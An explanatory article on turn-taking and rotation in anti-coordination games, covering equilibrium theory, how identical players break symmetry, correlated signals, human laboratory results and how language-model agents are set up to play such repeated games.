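# Turn-taking and rotation in anti-coordination games among people and AI agents

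## What problem does taking turns solve?

Turn-taking is a way of sharing something that only one party can use at a time. Two people may want the same parking space, two radios the same frequency, or two programs the same processor. Whoever gets it does better than whoever waits, but if both try to take it at once, they spoil it for each other. Parties who meet only once have to settle who goes without, but those who meet repeatedly can swap the better and worse roles each round, which game theorists call alternation. With more than two parties, this becomes a rotation, in which each gets the resource in a fixed order that repeats.

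Suppose two software agents share a server with one free processor slot per minute. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to submit a job or hold it back. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation*, had wireless channels and parking slots in mind, but their payoffs also fit this example. An agent that yields gets 0, an agent with the slot to itself gets 1, and two agents that collide each get −γ, where γ (gamma) is greater than zero. In this table and those below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player whose actions label the rows.

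| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 accesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 yields** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 accesses** | 1, 0 | −γ, −γ |

In an anti-coordination game, the players do best by choosing different actions and lose when they choose the same one. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) gives the condition as a set of inequalities, under which a player gets a higher payoff from whichever of the two actions the opponent does not play.

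The standard way to predict play in such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The processor game has two equilibria in pure strategies, where each player picks a definite action. In both, one agent accesses and the other yields. The third equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Each agent accesses with probability 1/(γ + 1), which is one half if an agent loses as much in a collision as it earns from a successful job. Both agents then earn 0 on average, because yielding earns 0 and the expected losses from collisions cancel the expected gains from accessing alone.

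The two pure equilibria waste nothing, but Cigler and Faltings object that they are unfair, since one agent never gets the slot, and that identical agents have trouble reaching them. They imagine two wireless sensors from the same production line sharing a single frequency. The factory could program half its sensors to transmit in odd time slots and half in even ones, but a random pair would be as likely to transmit in the same slots as in different ones. Symmetry breaking is the step by which players in identical positions come to take different roles, and any scheme of turns requires it once, at the start.

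### The Battle of the Sexes and the Battle of the Exes

In the processor game the agent that waits gets nothing. Much of the research on turn-taking uses games in which the worse role still pays something. The best known is the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used payoffs of 10 and 7:

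| | Player 2: football | Player 2: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

On its face this is the opposite of an anti-coordination game, because the players want to choose the same thing. The difference lies only in the names of the actions. Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, call it Tough to choose one's own favourite and Soft to choose the other player's. For player 1, Tough is football. For player 2, Tough is ballet. If both are Tough they end up at different events, and if both are Soft they also miss each other, each having gone to please the other. They meet only when one is Tough and the other Soft:

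| | Player 2: Tough (better shop) | Player 2: Soft (worse shop) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Tough (better shop)** | 0, 0 | 10, 7 |
| **Player 1: Soft (worse shop)** | 7, 10 | 0, 0 |

The labels in parentheses come from the Battle of the Exes, a game Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) devised for the experiments in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*. Two former partners take their coffee break at the same time in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they go to different shops, the one at the better shop gets a payoff of *a* and the other gets a smaller payoff of *b*. If they go to the same shop, both get zero. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 7, the table is identical to that of the relabelled Battle of the Sexes.

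Relabelling doesn't change the payoffs or the equilibria, but it changes how alternation appears in a record of play. A couple who alternate between football and ballet are in phase, because they choose the same event every evening and switch together. Two former partners who alternate between the shops make opposite moves every day, so they are in antiphase. The names can also help the players coordinate. Two strangers could separately think of the rule "both go to whichever event comes first in the alphabet", and it works for the couple. No such rule works with Tough and Soft, because two players who follow the same instruction make the same move and collide.

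### What alternation is worth

A single round of any of these games is called the stage game. In a repeated game, the same players play the stage game many times, and each can base their next move on what has happened so far. To compare ways of playing the repeated game, we need to measure both efficiency and fairness. Hawkins and Goldstone measure efficiency as the players' total earnings divided by the most they could have earned together. For fairness, they count the rounds in which each player got the higher payoff and divide the smaller count by the larger. A score of 1 means the players got the higher payoff equally often, and 0 means only one player ever got it.

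With payoffs of 10 and 7, either pure equilibrium is fully efficient. The players earn 17 between them every round, but the same player gets 10 each time.

The mixed equilibrium treats the players alike, but both earn little. Let *q* be the probability that a player is Tough. Against such an opponent, Tough earns 10 × (1 − *q*) on average and Soft earns 7 × *q*. The players are willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives *q* = 10/17, or about 59%. The chance that exactly one of them is Tough is then 2 × (10/17) × (7/17), or 48%, so they get nothing in more than half of all rounds. Each earns 70/17, or about 4.1 per round, well below the 7 a player would get by always giving way to a Tough opponent. If both tossed fair coins, they would earn slightly more, 4.25 each, but this is not an equilibrium. Against a coin-tosser, Tough earns 5 and Soft only 3.5, so both players would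 shift towards Tough.

Alternation keeps the 17 and splits it evenly, giving each player 10 in one round and 7 in the next.

| Pattern of play | Player 1, per round | Player 2, per round | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always player 1's favourite | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.48 | near 1 in a long game |
| Alternation | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1 | 1 |

The advantage of taking turns over randomising grows as the two roles become more unequal. Lau and Mui call the ratio of the better payoff to the worse one the degree of conflict, and show that it alone determines how often players choose Tough at the mixed equilibrium. With payoffs of 16 and 1, which also sum to 17, each player chooses Tough with probability 16/17. They then coordinate in about 11% of rounds, and each averages less than 1 per round. Once alternation is established, each player still averages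 8.5.

Lau and Mui quote the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who suspected in 1957 that players of the repeated game would alternate "after some preliminary jockeying". Luce and Raiffa were relying on introspection, so experiments are needed to show whether real players do this. Other patterns can also be both efficient and fair. Hawkins and Goldstone point out that if the better coffee came from a cart that turned up at random in one of two places, each player could keep to a different place and get the better coffee half the time. Both patterns are conventions, because each player follows the pattern expecting the others to follow it. But alternation only requires players to remember the last round, while keeping to fixed places depends on a random event that both players can rely on.

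### When a compromise is available

In the Battle of the Sexes the players have no way to share a single round evenly except by both getting nothing. Chicken differs in exactly this respect. Its traditional story has two drivers heading for each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. The game also goes by the names Snowdrift and Hawk-Dove, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* treats the three as mathematically equivalent. In terms of the server, suppose that each agent can submit a light job or a heavy one. Two light jobs run side by side, a heavy job slows a light one down, and two heavy jobs crash the machine. The payoffs here are those that Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used for Snowdrift:

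| | Agent 2: light | Agent 2: heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: light** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Agent 1: heavy** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two agents that always submit light jobs earn 3 each. Two agents that take turns submitting the heavy job each earn 5 in one round and 1 in the other, which also averages 3. Alternation therefore has no advantage in this version, and a pair that never alternates may have found an equally good solution that is easier to arrange.

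Alternating gives each player an average of half the sum of the two unequal payoffs, so it beats the compromise only when that sum is more than twice the compromise payoff. If the heavy job were worth 7 instead of 5, the sum would be 8, compared with 6 for twice the compromise payoff, and each agent would average 4 a round by taking turns. If instead the compromise were worth 4 and the other payoffs stayed as in the table, the sum would be 6, compared with 8, and the agents should keep to the compromise. Stark (2010), in *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation*, calls the versions of Chicken in which alternating beats the compromise TT-Chicken (for turn-taking).

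Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, in *How individuals learn to take turns*, conjecture that people tend to alternate when the condition holds and to settle on the symmetric outcome when it does not. They suggest that earlier work largely overlooked the question because theorists often ranked a game's four payoffs from 1 to 4 and used the ranks as the payoffs. In Chicken, this makes alternation and the symmetric outcome tie exactly, since 4 + 2 is twice 3, and so hides the versions in which alternating gives higher payoffs. Browning and Colman (2004), in *Evolution of coordinated alternating reciprocity in repeated dyadic games*, had found the same divide between games by simulating evolution. Alternation emerged in the Battle of the Sexes and in a related game called Leader, while Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma led to symmetric cooperation. If the conjecture of Helbing and colleagues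 is right, a large enough payoff for the better role should move players towards alternating in Chicken too.

The condition also holds in some games that are not anti-coordination games. Helbing and colleagues studied two drivers who choose every day between a freeway and a side road. If both take the freeway, each scores 0. If they split up, the freeway driver scores 300 and the other loses 100, and if both take the side road, each loses 200. In any single round, the freeway is the better choice whatever the other driver does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take it. The condition still holds because 300 − 100 is more than twice 0, and drivers who alternate average 100 each. Alternating is harder for them than for the couple in the Battle of the Sexes, because the driver on the side road would do better that day by switching to the freeway, whereas neither member of the couple can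 gain by going elsewhere alone, even on an evening at the other's preferred event.

### More than two claimants

Real processors and radio channels often have many potential users. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games for such cases in 1973. In these games, each player's payoff depends on how many others use the same resource. The El Farol bar problem is similar and involves a bar that is worth visiting only when it is not too full. Every such resource has a capacity, the number of users it can serve in one round before it overloads.

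How much a rotation can achieve depends on how crowding affects the resource. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes several payoff rules for a single prize. The table applies three of them to four agents and a prize of 12. An agent that stays away gets nothing.

| Agents claiming the prize | Equal split: each gets | Threshold rule: each gets | Steep crowding: each gets |
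|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |

In a perfect rotation, each agent gets the whole prize once every four rounds, an average of 3 per round. Under the equal split, which is the classic congestion payoff, the four agents also average 3 each if they all claim the prize every round, so taking turns would change when each agent gets its share but not the average. Under the steep rule, which divides the prize by the square of the number of claimants, all claiming every round gives each agent only a quarter of what rotation would. Under the threshold rule, the agents get nothing if they all claim the prize at once. This rule comes from the Honey-Jar Game of Papadopoulos and colleagues, in which bear cubs reach for one jar and jam the opening if they all reach together.

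### How a language model plays

None of these definitions requires the players to be human. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. A language-model agent is a program that uses such a model to choose its next action based on the current situation and the history.

In the experiments of Akata and colleagues, the software turned the payoff table into sentences stating how many points each player wins for each combination of choices. It labelled the options J and F instead of football and ballet, and stated that the game would last ten rounds. Each player's prompt gave that player's own payoffs. After each round, the software added both choices and the points won to each player's history, then sent the rules, the history and the question again. A player has no memory apart from the prompt, so the model has to detect any pattern of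 turns from the list of past rounds.

Other experimenters vary what goes into that text. Lorè and colleagues asked for A or B and did not tell the agents how many rounds there would be. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), each agent chooses between attacking and doing nothing. It returns a message and its reasoning along with the action, and later prompts include its own past reasoning. Such an agent could write down a plan to yield now and take the next turn, then read that plan in a later prompt, while an agent that sees only moves and points would have to work the plan out again.

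A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next word. Lorè and colleagues set it to 0.8, so the same prompt could produce A one time and B another. Without this randomness, two copies of one model given identical prompts in the Snowdrift game would make the same first move. Their histories would then match, so they would keep making the same move in every later round.

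## When is alternation an equilibrium, and how can two players start it without talking?

Luce and Raiffa guessed that players would settle on alternation after some jockeying. This leaves open whether either player could gain by breaking the pattern once they are taking turns, and how two players who cannot talk settle who gets the better role first.

### Keeping to the turns

Suppose that in the Battle of the Sexes, with payoffs of 10 and 7, player 1 is Tough in odd rounds and Soft in even ones. Player 2 does the opposite, and both stick to this schedule whatever happens. A player who broke the schedule in any round would get 0 instead of 7 or 10 and would not change what the other does later, so the schedule is an equilibrium.

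Players can keep alternating without punishments, because they play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round. The schedule would hold even if they cared only about the present round or knew which round was last. It also works in the processor game, where an agent that claims the slot out of turn only causes a collision.

In other games the player with the worse role can do better today by refusing it. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, compare the payoff of the worse role with what each player gets when both are Tough. If the worse role pays more, alternation can be an equilibrium however impatient the players are. If it pays less, they have to be patient enough. One of their examples is an unusual version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both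 prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 2.3, 2.3 | −1, 6 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 6, −1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting is the Tough action here. Players who take turns defecting average 2.5 per round, more than the 2.3 from steady cooperation. But the player whose turn it is to cooperate gets −1 and could get 2 by defecting. If the other player let this pass, the cheat would get 2 whenever it was their turn to cooperate and still get 6 whenever it was their turn to defect. The players therefore need a threat, and the harshest is to defect forever after a missed turn. This leaves the cheat with 2 per round, and no punishment can lower that because a player can always get at least 2 by defecting.

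Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ (delta), which is how much a point in the next round is worth now. It can reflect impatience or the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows. A game that continues with probability 0.9 after each round lasts ten rounds on average.

By cooperating on a bad turn, a player gives up 3 points now (−1 instead of 2) and gains 4 points in the next round (6 instead of 2). The same exchange comes up every two rounds. The player therefore keeps to the turns if 4δ is at least 3, which means a δ of at least 0.75. The general formula for the threshold is:

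δ = (payoff when both are Tough − worse role) / (better role − payoff when both are Tough)

For the two drivers who alternate between the freeway and the side road, the formula gives 100/300, or one third. They need less patience because the driver on the side road gives up 100 today for a gain of 300 tomorrow.

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, steady cooperation takes more patience than taking turns. A player who defects from steady cooperation gains 3.7 points at once and loses only 0.3 points in each later round, so the loss deters defection only if δ is at least 0.925. Players whose δ is between 0.75 and 0.925 can sustain turn-taking but not steady cooperation.

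### Settling who goes first

The odd-and-even schedule requires the players to know which of them is player 1. Identical players, like the two sensors from the same production line, do not know this. In *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012) conclude that any advice such players can be sure of following must give both the same strategy, meaning a complete rule for what to do after every possible history. This restriction disappears if the players can see a difference between themselves. For example, if both know that one is a man and the other a woman, the advice can be that the woman goes first.

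Two players with the same strategy can still make different moves if the strategy involves randomising. The first round in which their moves differ breaks the symmetry, because from then on both can tell who was Tough and who was Soft. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) analyses this use of the past in games where the players have identical preferences. In some of its examples, the players treat a successful round as a precedent. It becomes a focal point, a solution that stands out so clearly that each player expects the other to choose it. In other examples, players sometimes make early moves that can only lower their immediate payoff, in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

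Lau and Mui adapted the idea to the Battle of the Sexes, where the players disagree about which success they would prefer. They call their strategy "turn taking with independent randomizations". In the version from their 2011 paper, it has four steps:

1. In the first round, each player is independently Tough with probability *p* and Soft otherwise.
2. As long as both make the same move, they randomise again with the same *p*.
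3. Once their moves differ, each player copies the other's last move in every later round, so they alternate.
4. If anyone misses a turn, both go back to randomising.

As in the mixed equilibrium of a single round, Tough and Soft must be equally good against an opponent who plays Tough with probability *p*, and this condition determines *p*. The example below uses payoffs of 10 and 7 and a δ of 0.9. All values are discounted averages per round, so the current round has a weight of 0.1 and all later rounds together have a weight of 0.9.

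The first step is to find what the turns are worth once they have begun. Let *H* be the value to the player who has the better role now, and *L* the value to the player who has the worse one. They swap in the next round, so:

*H* = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × *L*

*L* = 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × *H*

The solution is *H* = 8.58 and *L* = 8.42. Going first is worth slightly more, because the better payoff comes a round earlier.

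Now let *W* be what each player expects while they are still randomising. If both make the same move, they get nothing in this round and face the same situation in the next, which is worth 0.9*W*. A player who is Tough collides with probability *p* and otherwise starts the turns in the better role. A player who is Soft starts them in the worse role with probability *p* and otherwise has to try again. Both choices must be worth *W*:

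Tough: *W* = *p* × 0.9*W* + (1 − *p*) × 8.58

Soft: *W* = *p* × 8.42 + (1 − *p*) × 0.9*W*

Solving each equation for *W* gives 8.58(1 − *p*)/(1 − 0.9*p*) for Tough and 8.42*p*/(0.1 + 0.9*p*) for Soft. Setting the two equal and clearing the fractions leaves a quadratic equation:

2.7*p*² + 29.6*p* − 16.3 = 0

Its only solution between 0 and 1 is *p* = 0.525, and putting this back into either expression gives *W* = 7.72.

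Each player therefore insists on the better role a little more than half the time. Their moves differ in about half of all rounds, so on average they succeed in the second round. Each expects 7.72 per round, which is less than the 8.5 they would average if they knew from the start who went first, but far more than the 4.1 they get if they randomise forever. The threat in step 4 is also strong enough to make players take turns. A player who accepts the worse role when it is due expects 8.42, while one who refuses gets nothing now and has to start again, which is worth 0.9 × 7.72 = 6.95. Lau and Mui show that any other punishment that deters players from missing turns leads to the same *p*.

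The prospect of a turn in the next round makes players less likely to be Tough in this one. The effect is greatest when the roles are very unequal. With payoffs of 16 and 1, each player's chance of being Tough falls from 94% to 62%, and the expected payoff rises from less than 1 to 7.64.

Alternation is harder to start in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Even with a δ of 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.75, each player defects with probability 0.92 while randomising, so the pair take about seven rounds on average to make different moves for the first time. This delay removes most of the gain from taking turns. Each player expects 2.32 per round, barely more than the 2.3 from steady cooperation, which cannot be sustained at this δ.

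Lau and Mui prove that a wider gap between the roles always lengthens the jockeying in games like this Prisoner's Dilemma, but they found an exception in Chicken. In their example, each player gets 90 if both are Soft and 10 if both are Tough, the two unequal payoffs add up to 200, and δ is 0.6. When the unequal payoffs are 160 and 40, the fear of a crash keeps *p* at 0.48. Widening the gap slightly raises *p* to one half, where the moves are most likely to differ, so the players start alternating sooner. If the gap widens further, *p* rises above one half and the delay grows again.

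### Equal shares and the length of the fight

In Haller and Crawford's setting, players who have once coordinated can either repeat their moves or alternate, and both are equally good. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, objected that this leaves them with a new coordination problem. Suppose two players play twice, and each earns 1 in a round if their moves differ and 0 if not. If one repeats the move after a successful first round and the other swaps, they collide. Before play starts, their chance of succeeding in the second round is therefore 3/4 if they use the same rule and 1/4 if they use different ones. They have no reason to prefer either rule, so they may as well pick one at random, which makes the chance 1/2, the same as if they had ignored the first round. Goyal and Janssen had made a similar point.

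Bhaskar's solution relies on the players wanting different things. The two rules are then no longer equally good. Bhaskar calls it a bourgeois convention when the players keep the roles from their first successful round, and an egalitarian one when they even out the payoffs afterwards. Under the bourgeois convention, one different round decides who gets the better role for good, so both players fight harder over it. The equations from the worked example show how much harder. Only the values of *H* and *L* change:

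| After the first round with different moves | Chance of being Tough before it | Average rounds needed | Expected payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap every round | 0.53 | 2.0 | 7.72 |
| Swap every ten rounds | 0.70 | 2.4 | 7.46 |
| Never swap | 0.82 | 3.4 | 6.85 |

Players who never swap expect even less than the 7 they would get by always giving way. Lau and Mui prove that the expected payoff falls as players wait more rounds between swaps, so players have a reason to swap every round.

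More patience does not help players who never swap. As δ approaches 1, a delay of a given length reduces their payoff less, but they also fight for longer. The two effects offset each other, and their expected payoff approaches only 7, compared with 8.5 for players who take turns.

Kuzmics and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. For patient players, an equal split is the only fully efficient outcome that a symmetric equilibrium can support. If both players simply followed the same strategy, whether or not it was in their interest, patient players could end up with almost any division of the payoffs. Incentives rule out the unequal divisions, because when a strategy promises one player a larger share, each player can gain by holding out for it, which wastes rounds. The proof covers equilibria in which players randomise in the same way until their moves differ and then follow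 a plan that depends only on who made which move. Kuzmics and colleagues expect the result to hold more widely.

Kuzmics and colleagues also derive a limit for the most extreme case, in which the better role gives a payoff of 1 and the worse one 0. Even a very patient player who does better than the other can't expect more than three quarters of the total payoff, counting the rounds lost at the start.

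This argument holds even if the players don't care about fairness and each wants only a high payoff. An equal arrangement gives both of them more because they spend less time fighting over it.

### When both players can see a signal

All of this assumes that the players can coordinate only through their own past moves. If both can see the same signal, they can coordinate from the start. Suppose the couple toss a coin before each evening, and both take heads to mean football and tails to mean ballet. If one expects the other to follow the coin, following it is the best choice, because going elsewhere alone brings 0. Each has an expected payoff of 8.5 from the first evening, and the method works even if they meet only once.

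The coin and the rule for using it form a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each player receives a signal that recommends an action, and no player can gain by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs. The couple share one source of chance, whereas players in the mixed equilibrium randomise separately.

The coin divides the evenings equally only on average. Over ten evenings, it gives each person exactly five favourites about a quarter of the time. A calendar both can see would work just as well as the coin as a signal. If they agree on football on odd dates and ballet on even ones, they start alternating without delay and their shares stay almost equal.

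The signals can also be private, which sometimes makes them more valuable. In the server version of Chicken, suppose two agents running light jobs get 4 each, an agent running a heavy job beside a light one gets 5 while the other gets 1, and two running heavy jobs get nothing. In a single round the agents can't rely on both going light, because either would gain by switching to heavy. A public coin that decides which agent goes heavy gives each of them 3 on average. A scheduler can raise that average by picking one of three plans with equal probability (both light, only agent 1 heavy, or only agent 2 heavy) and telling each agent only its own part. An agent told to go heavy knows the other is light, so it gets 5 by obeying and 4 by disobeying. An agent told to go light knows the other is equally likely to be light or heavy. Either choice gives it 2.5 on average, so it gains nothing by disobeying.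 If both obey, each averages 3.33.

A signal only helps if both players interpret it the same way. Heads could just as well mean ballet, so players who had never discussed it would have to guess. Bhaskar raises the same difficulty for players who exchange messages before they play. For every rule that assigns roles based on a pair of different messages, the opposite rule would work equally well. Players avoid this problem if the signal names the action directly or if they already share a language.

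Cigler and Faltings propose what they call the market convention for many agents and many identical resources. Agents pay for the resources they use and observe a global signal that allows them to alternate.

### Many equilibria besides alternation

These results all show that alternation is possible, but not that players will choose it. In ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes, there are 1,024 sequences in which the players reach one of the two pure stage-game equilibria every round. All of them are fully efficient equilibria of the repeated game. In 252 of them each player gets their favourite outcome five times, but only two alternate every round. There are also inefficient equilibria, including one in which the players randomise in every round. According to the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, almost any division of payoffs can be an equilibrium if players are patient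 enough and each gets more than they could guarantee alone. Romero and Zhang (2018) point out in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games* that this covers every feasible division in the Battle of the Sexes.

If identical players must use the same strategy and want the most efficient equilibrium, they need roughly equal shares. Many orders of turns provide these, and alternation is not always the best. Bhaskar shows that when the discount factor δ is one half or less, the unique best convention is to swap roles once, after the first round in which the players choose different actions, and then stay. That round matters at least as much as all later rounds together, so the player who got the worse role in it needs the better role in every later round to catch up as far as possible. When δ is above one half, infinitely many orders equalise the payoffs exactly.

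Simple alternation is not quite one of those orders, because the player who goes first always stays slightly ahead. Kuzmics and colleagues looked for the order that is most nearly equal for all very patient players. In each round, it gives the better role to whichever player has the lower discounted total so far. If A goes first, the order begins A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B. This is the Thue-Morse sequence, and for patient enough players it leaves a smaller gap between their discounted totals than any pattern that repeats after a fixed number of rounds.

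Kuzmics and colleagues nevertheless expect players to alternate, because alternation is simpler. They measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest finite automaton that can carry it out. A finite automaton is an idealised machine with a fixed number of internal states that it moves between as the game goes on. Alternation needs three states: randomise, be Tough and be Soft. No finite automaton can carry out the Thue-Morse order, because working out the next turn requires ever more memory.

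Alternation is selected because it is the simplest of the efficient strategies. Simplicity alone would not select it, since never swapping also takes only three states. The result also depends on how one measures complexity. Kuzmics and colleagues note that a very short program with unlimited memory can produce the Thue-Morse order, so a player who could run such a program might not find it complicated. Such a player would still gain little, because in the worked example an order that equalised the payoffs exactly would raise each player's expected payoff by less than 0.004 per round.

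Fairness supports alternation too, but it gives a clear answer only when the players' payoffs mirror each other. Romero and Zhang consider a game in which one player gets 20 from their preferred outcome, the other gets 10 from theirs, and the player in the worse role gets nothing. Three reasonable principles then recommend three different patterns:

| Principle | Pattern | Player 1, per round | Player 2, per round |
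|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always player 1's favourite | 20 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | Alternate | 10 | 5 |
| Equal payoff | Player 1's favourite once, then player 2's twice | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Equal payoffs also require a more complex strategy than alternation, and the strategy gets more complex as the gap between the players' payoffs grows. Two players who both want to be fair can therefore still fail to coordinate. In Romero and Zhang's experiment with lopsided games, fewer than half of the attempts ended in coordination.

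## How often do people take turns in two-player experiments, and how do they learn to?

In most experiments where players can't talk and their payoffs mirror each other, between about a fifth and two thirds of pairs take turns. Those that do usually start within the first ten rounds. In the other pairs, either both players keep demanding the better role, or one player keeps it and the other gives way.

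Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, used a game about two fishermen, each of whom chooses between a good fishing spot and a bad one. A fisherman alone at a spot gets all its fish, and two at the same spot split them. Going to the good spot is the Tough action. The experiment had two versions:

| Payoff to each fisherman | Low conflict | High conflict |
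|---|---|---|
| Alone at the good spot | 98 | 120 |
| Both at the good spot | 49 | 60 |
| Alone at the bad spot | 42 | 20 |
| Both at the bad spot | 21 | 10 |

Half of the good spot is worth more than the whole bad spot, so in a single round the good spot is the better choice whatever the other fisherman does. Fishermen who alternate average 70 per round in both the low-conflict and high-conflict versions. The threshold formula for games of this kind gives a minimum continuation probability of 1/7 for low conflict and 2/3 for high conflict. Cason and colleagues used 9/10, rolling a ten-sided die after each round to decide whether the match continued. Their 192 students in Hong Kong each played seven matches, each with a new partner.

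In *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015) had 16 pairs play each of three games for 30 rounds, and told the players the number of rounds. One game was a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 20 and 10. In the other two, as in the fishing game, a player always earned more in a single round by playing Tough, whatever the other did. If both played Tough, each got 11. If only one did, that player got 20 and the other 10 in the low-conflict game, or 29 and 1 in the high-conflict game.

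In *Learning to Alternate*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) had about 20 pairs play 40 rounds of the Battle of the Sexes in each of four conditions. The payoffs were either symmetric (15 and 9) or asymmetric, with 20 and 10 at one player's favourite outcome and 17 and 9 at the other's. Players saw either the whole payoff table or only their own payoffs.

In an experiment from *Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory* (Zhao, 2021), 84 students played twelve two-minute games of the Battle of the Sexes with changing partners. Some played each game as 20 six-second rounds. Others played in continuous time, where they could switch actions at any moment and earned points for as long as their actions matched.

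| Experiment (players could not talk) | Length | Took turns | Settled on one player's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and colleagues, low conflict | 10 rounds on average | 40% | – |
| Cason and colleagues, high conflict | 10 rounds on average | 19% | – |
| Sibly and colleagues, Battle of the Sexes | 30 rounds | 63% | not counted |
| Sibly and colleagues, low conflict | 30 rounds | 69% | – |
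| Sibly and colleagues, high conflict | 30 rounds | 56% | – |
| Arifovic and Ledyard, symmetric, all payoffs known | 40 rounds | 40% | 30% |
| Arifovic and Ledyard, lopsided, all payoffs known | 40 rounds | 40% | 55% |
| Arifovic and Ledyard, symmetric, own payoffs known | 40 rounds | 29% | 52% |
| Arifovic and Ledyard, lopsided, own payoffs known | 40 rounds | 5% | 65% |
| Zhao, separate rounds | 20 rounds | 53% | 6% |
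| Zhao, continuous time | 2 minutes | 24% | 23% |

The dashes mark games in which always giving way earns a player less than always being Tough, so one player keeping the better role is not an equilibrium. Pairs who fail to take turns in these games usually fight. In the fishing experiment, these pairs chose the good spot 93% of the time. In the Battle of the Sexes, fighting earns almost nothing, and many pairs settle on one player's favourite instead.

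Arifovic and Ledyard's figures probably overstate how many pairs settle this way. They classified each pair by its last four rounds, so two players who swapped every five rounds could count as having settled. Something like this happened in 16% of their experiments. Zhao looked at the whole second half of each game and found far fewer one-sided pairs when play was in rounds.

Pairs that alternate tend to start early. In the fishing game, the median pair needed three rounds to establish the pattern, which means it alternated from the start. In three of the four conditions of Arifovic and Ledyard, alternation began around round 8 on average. In the fourth, where payoffs were lopsided and players saw only their own payoffs, just one pair alternated, and it took 18 rounds. The pattern also tends to last, since pairs established it and then lost it in only 9 of the 664 fishing matches.

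Short matches may partly explain the lower rates in the fishing game. Half lasted seven rounds or fewer, and pairs were more likely to take turns the longer a match went on, although the percentages above already leave out matches of four rounds or fewer. In the experiment by Sibly and colleagues, pairs knew they had 30 rounds, so they had more time to find the pattern and more to gain from it. Turn-taking was even more common in a two-player experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, at 93% according to Sibly and colleagues and more than 80% according to Romero and Zhang.

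### Payoffs, talk and the last round

A wider gap between the roles halved turn-taking in the fishing game but made little difference in Sibly and colleagues' experiment, where the number of pairs taking turns fell from 11 out of 16 to 9. The payoffs may explain why. In both experiments, giving way to a Tough partner left a player worse off in the high-conflict version. In the fishing game, that version also reduced the benefit of alternating over fighting, from 21 points per round to 10, whereas Sibly and colleagues kept this benefit at 4 points in both versions. With only 16 pairs per game, however, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

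Zhao varied the ratio of the better payoff to the worse one from 1.4 to 10 and found no significant effect on how often players coordinated. Each student played with all the ratios, so habits from one game may have carried over to the next.

Players also alternate less when they don't know each other's payoffs. In Arifovic and Ledyard's experiment, the difference was small when payoffs were symmetric. 8 of 20 pairs alternated when they knew each other's payoffs, compared with 6 of 21 when they didn't. When payoffs were lopsided, 8 pairs alternated with that knowledge and 1 without it.

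Talking has the largest effect on whether pairs take turns. Sibly and colleagues let some pairs exchange free, non-binding messages, which economists call cheap talk. Across the three games, 47 of 48 pairs with messages took turns, compared with 30 of 48 without.

In the two games where Tough is always better in a single round, an agreement to take turns can fail if both players know that round 30 is the last. The player due to be Soft in that round gains by playing Tough instead. A partner who expects this has no reason to be Soft in round 29, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. So if all players cared only about points and expected the same of each other, they would never take turns.

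Sibly and colleagues explain why people take turns by assuming that some value cooperation for its own sake. In the low-conflict game, a selfish player who is due to be Soft in round 29 loses 1 point by doing so (10 instead of 11), but gains 9 points in round 30 (20 instead of 11) if the partner then accepts the worse role. The player should therefore take the Soft role if the chance that the partner will accept is at least 1/9. In the high-conflict game, the player loses 10 points and could gain 18, so the chance must be at least 5/9. The formula is the same as the one for δ, with the partner's reliability in place of patience.

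Among the pairs that took turns without messages, 4 of 11 in the low-conflict game and 5 of 9 in the high-conflict game continued through the last round. The others all stopped in the last round or the one before. With messages, 23 of 32 pairs continued through the last round.

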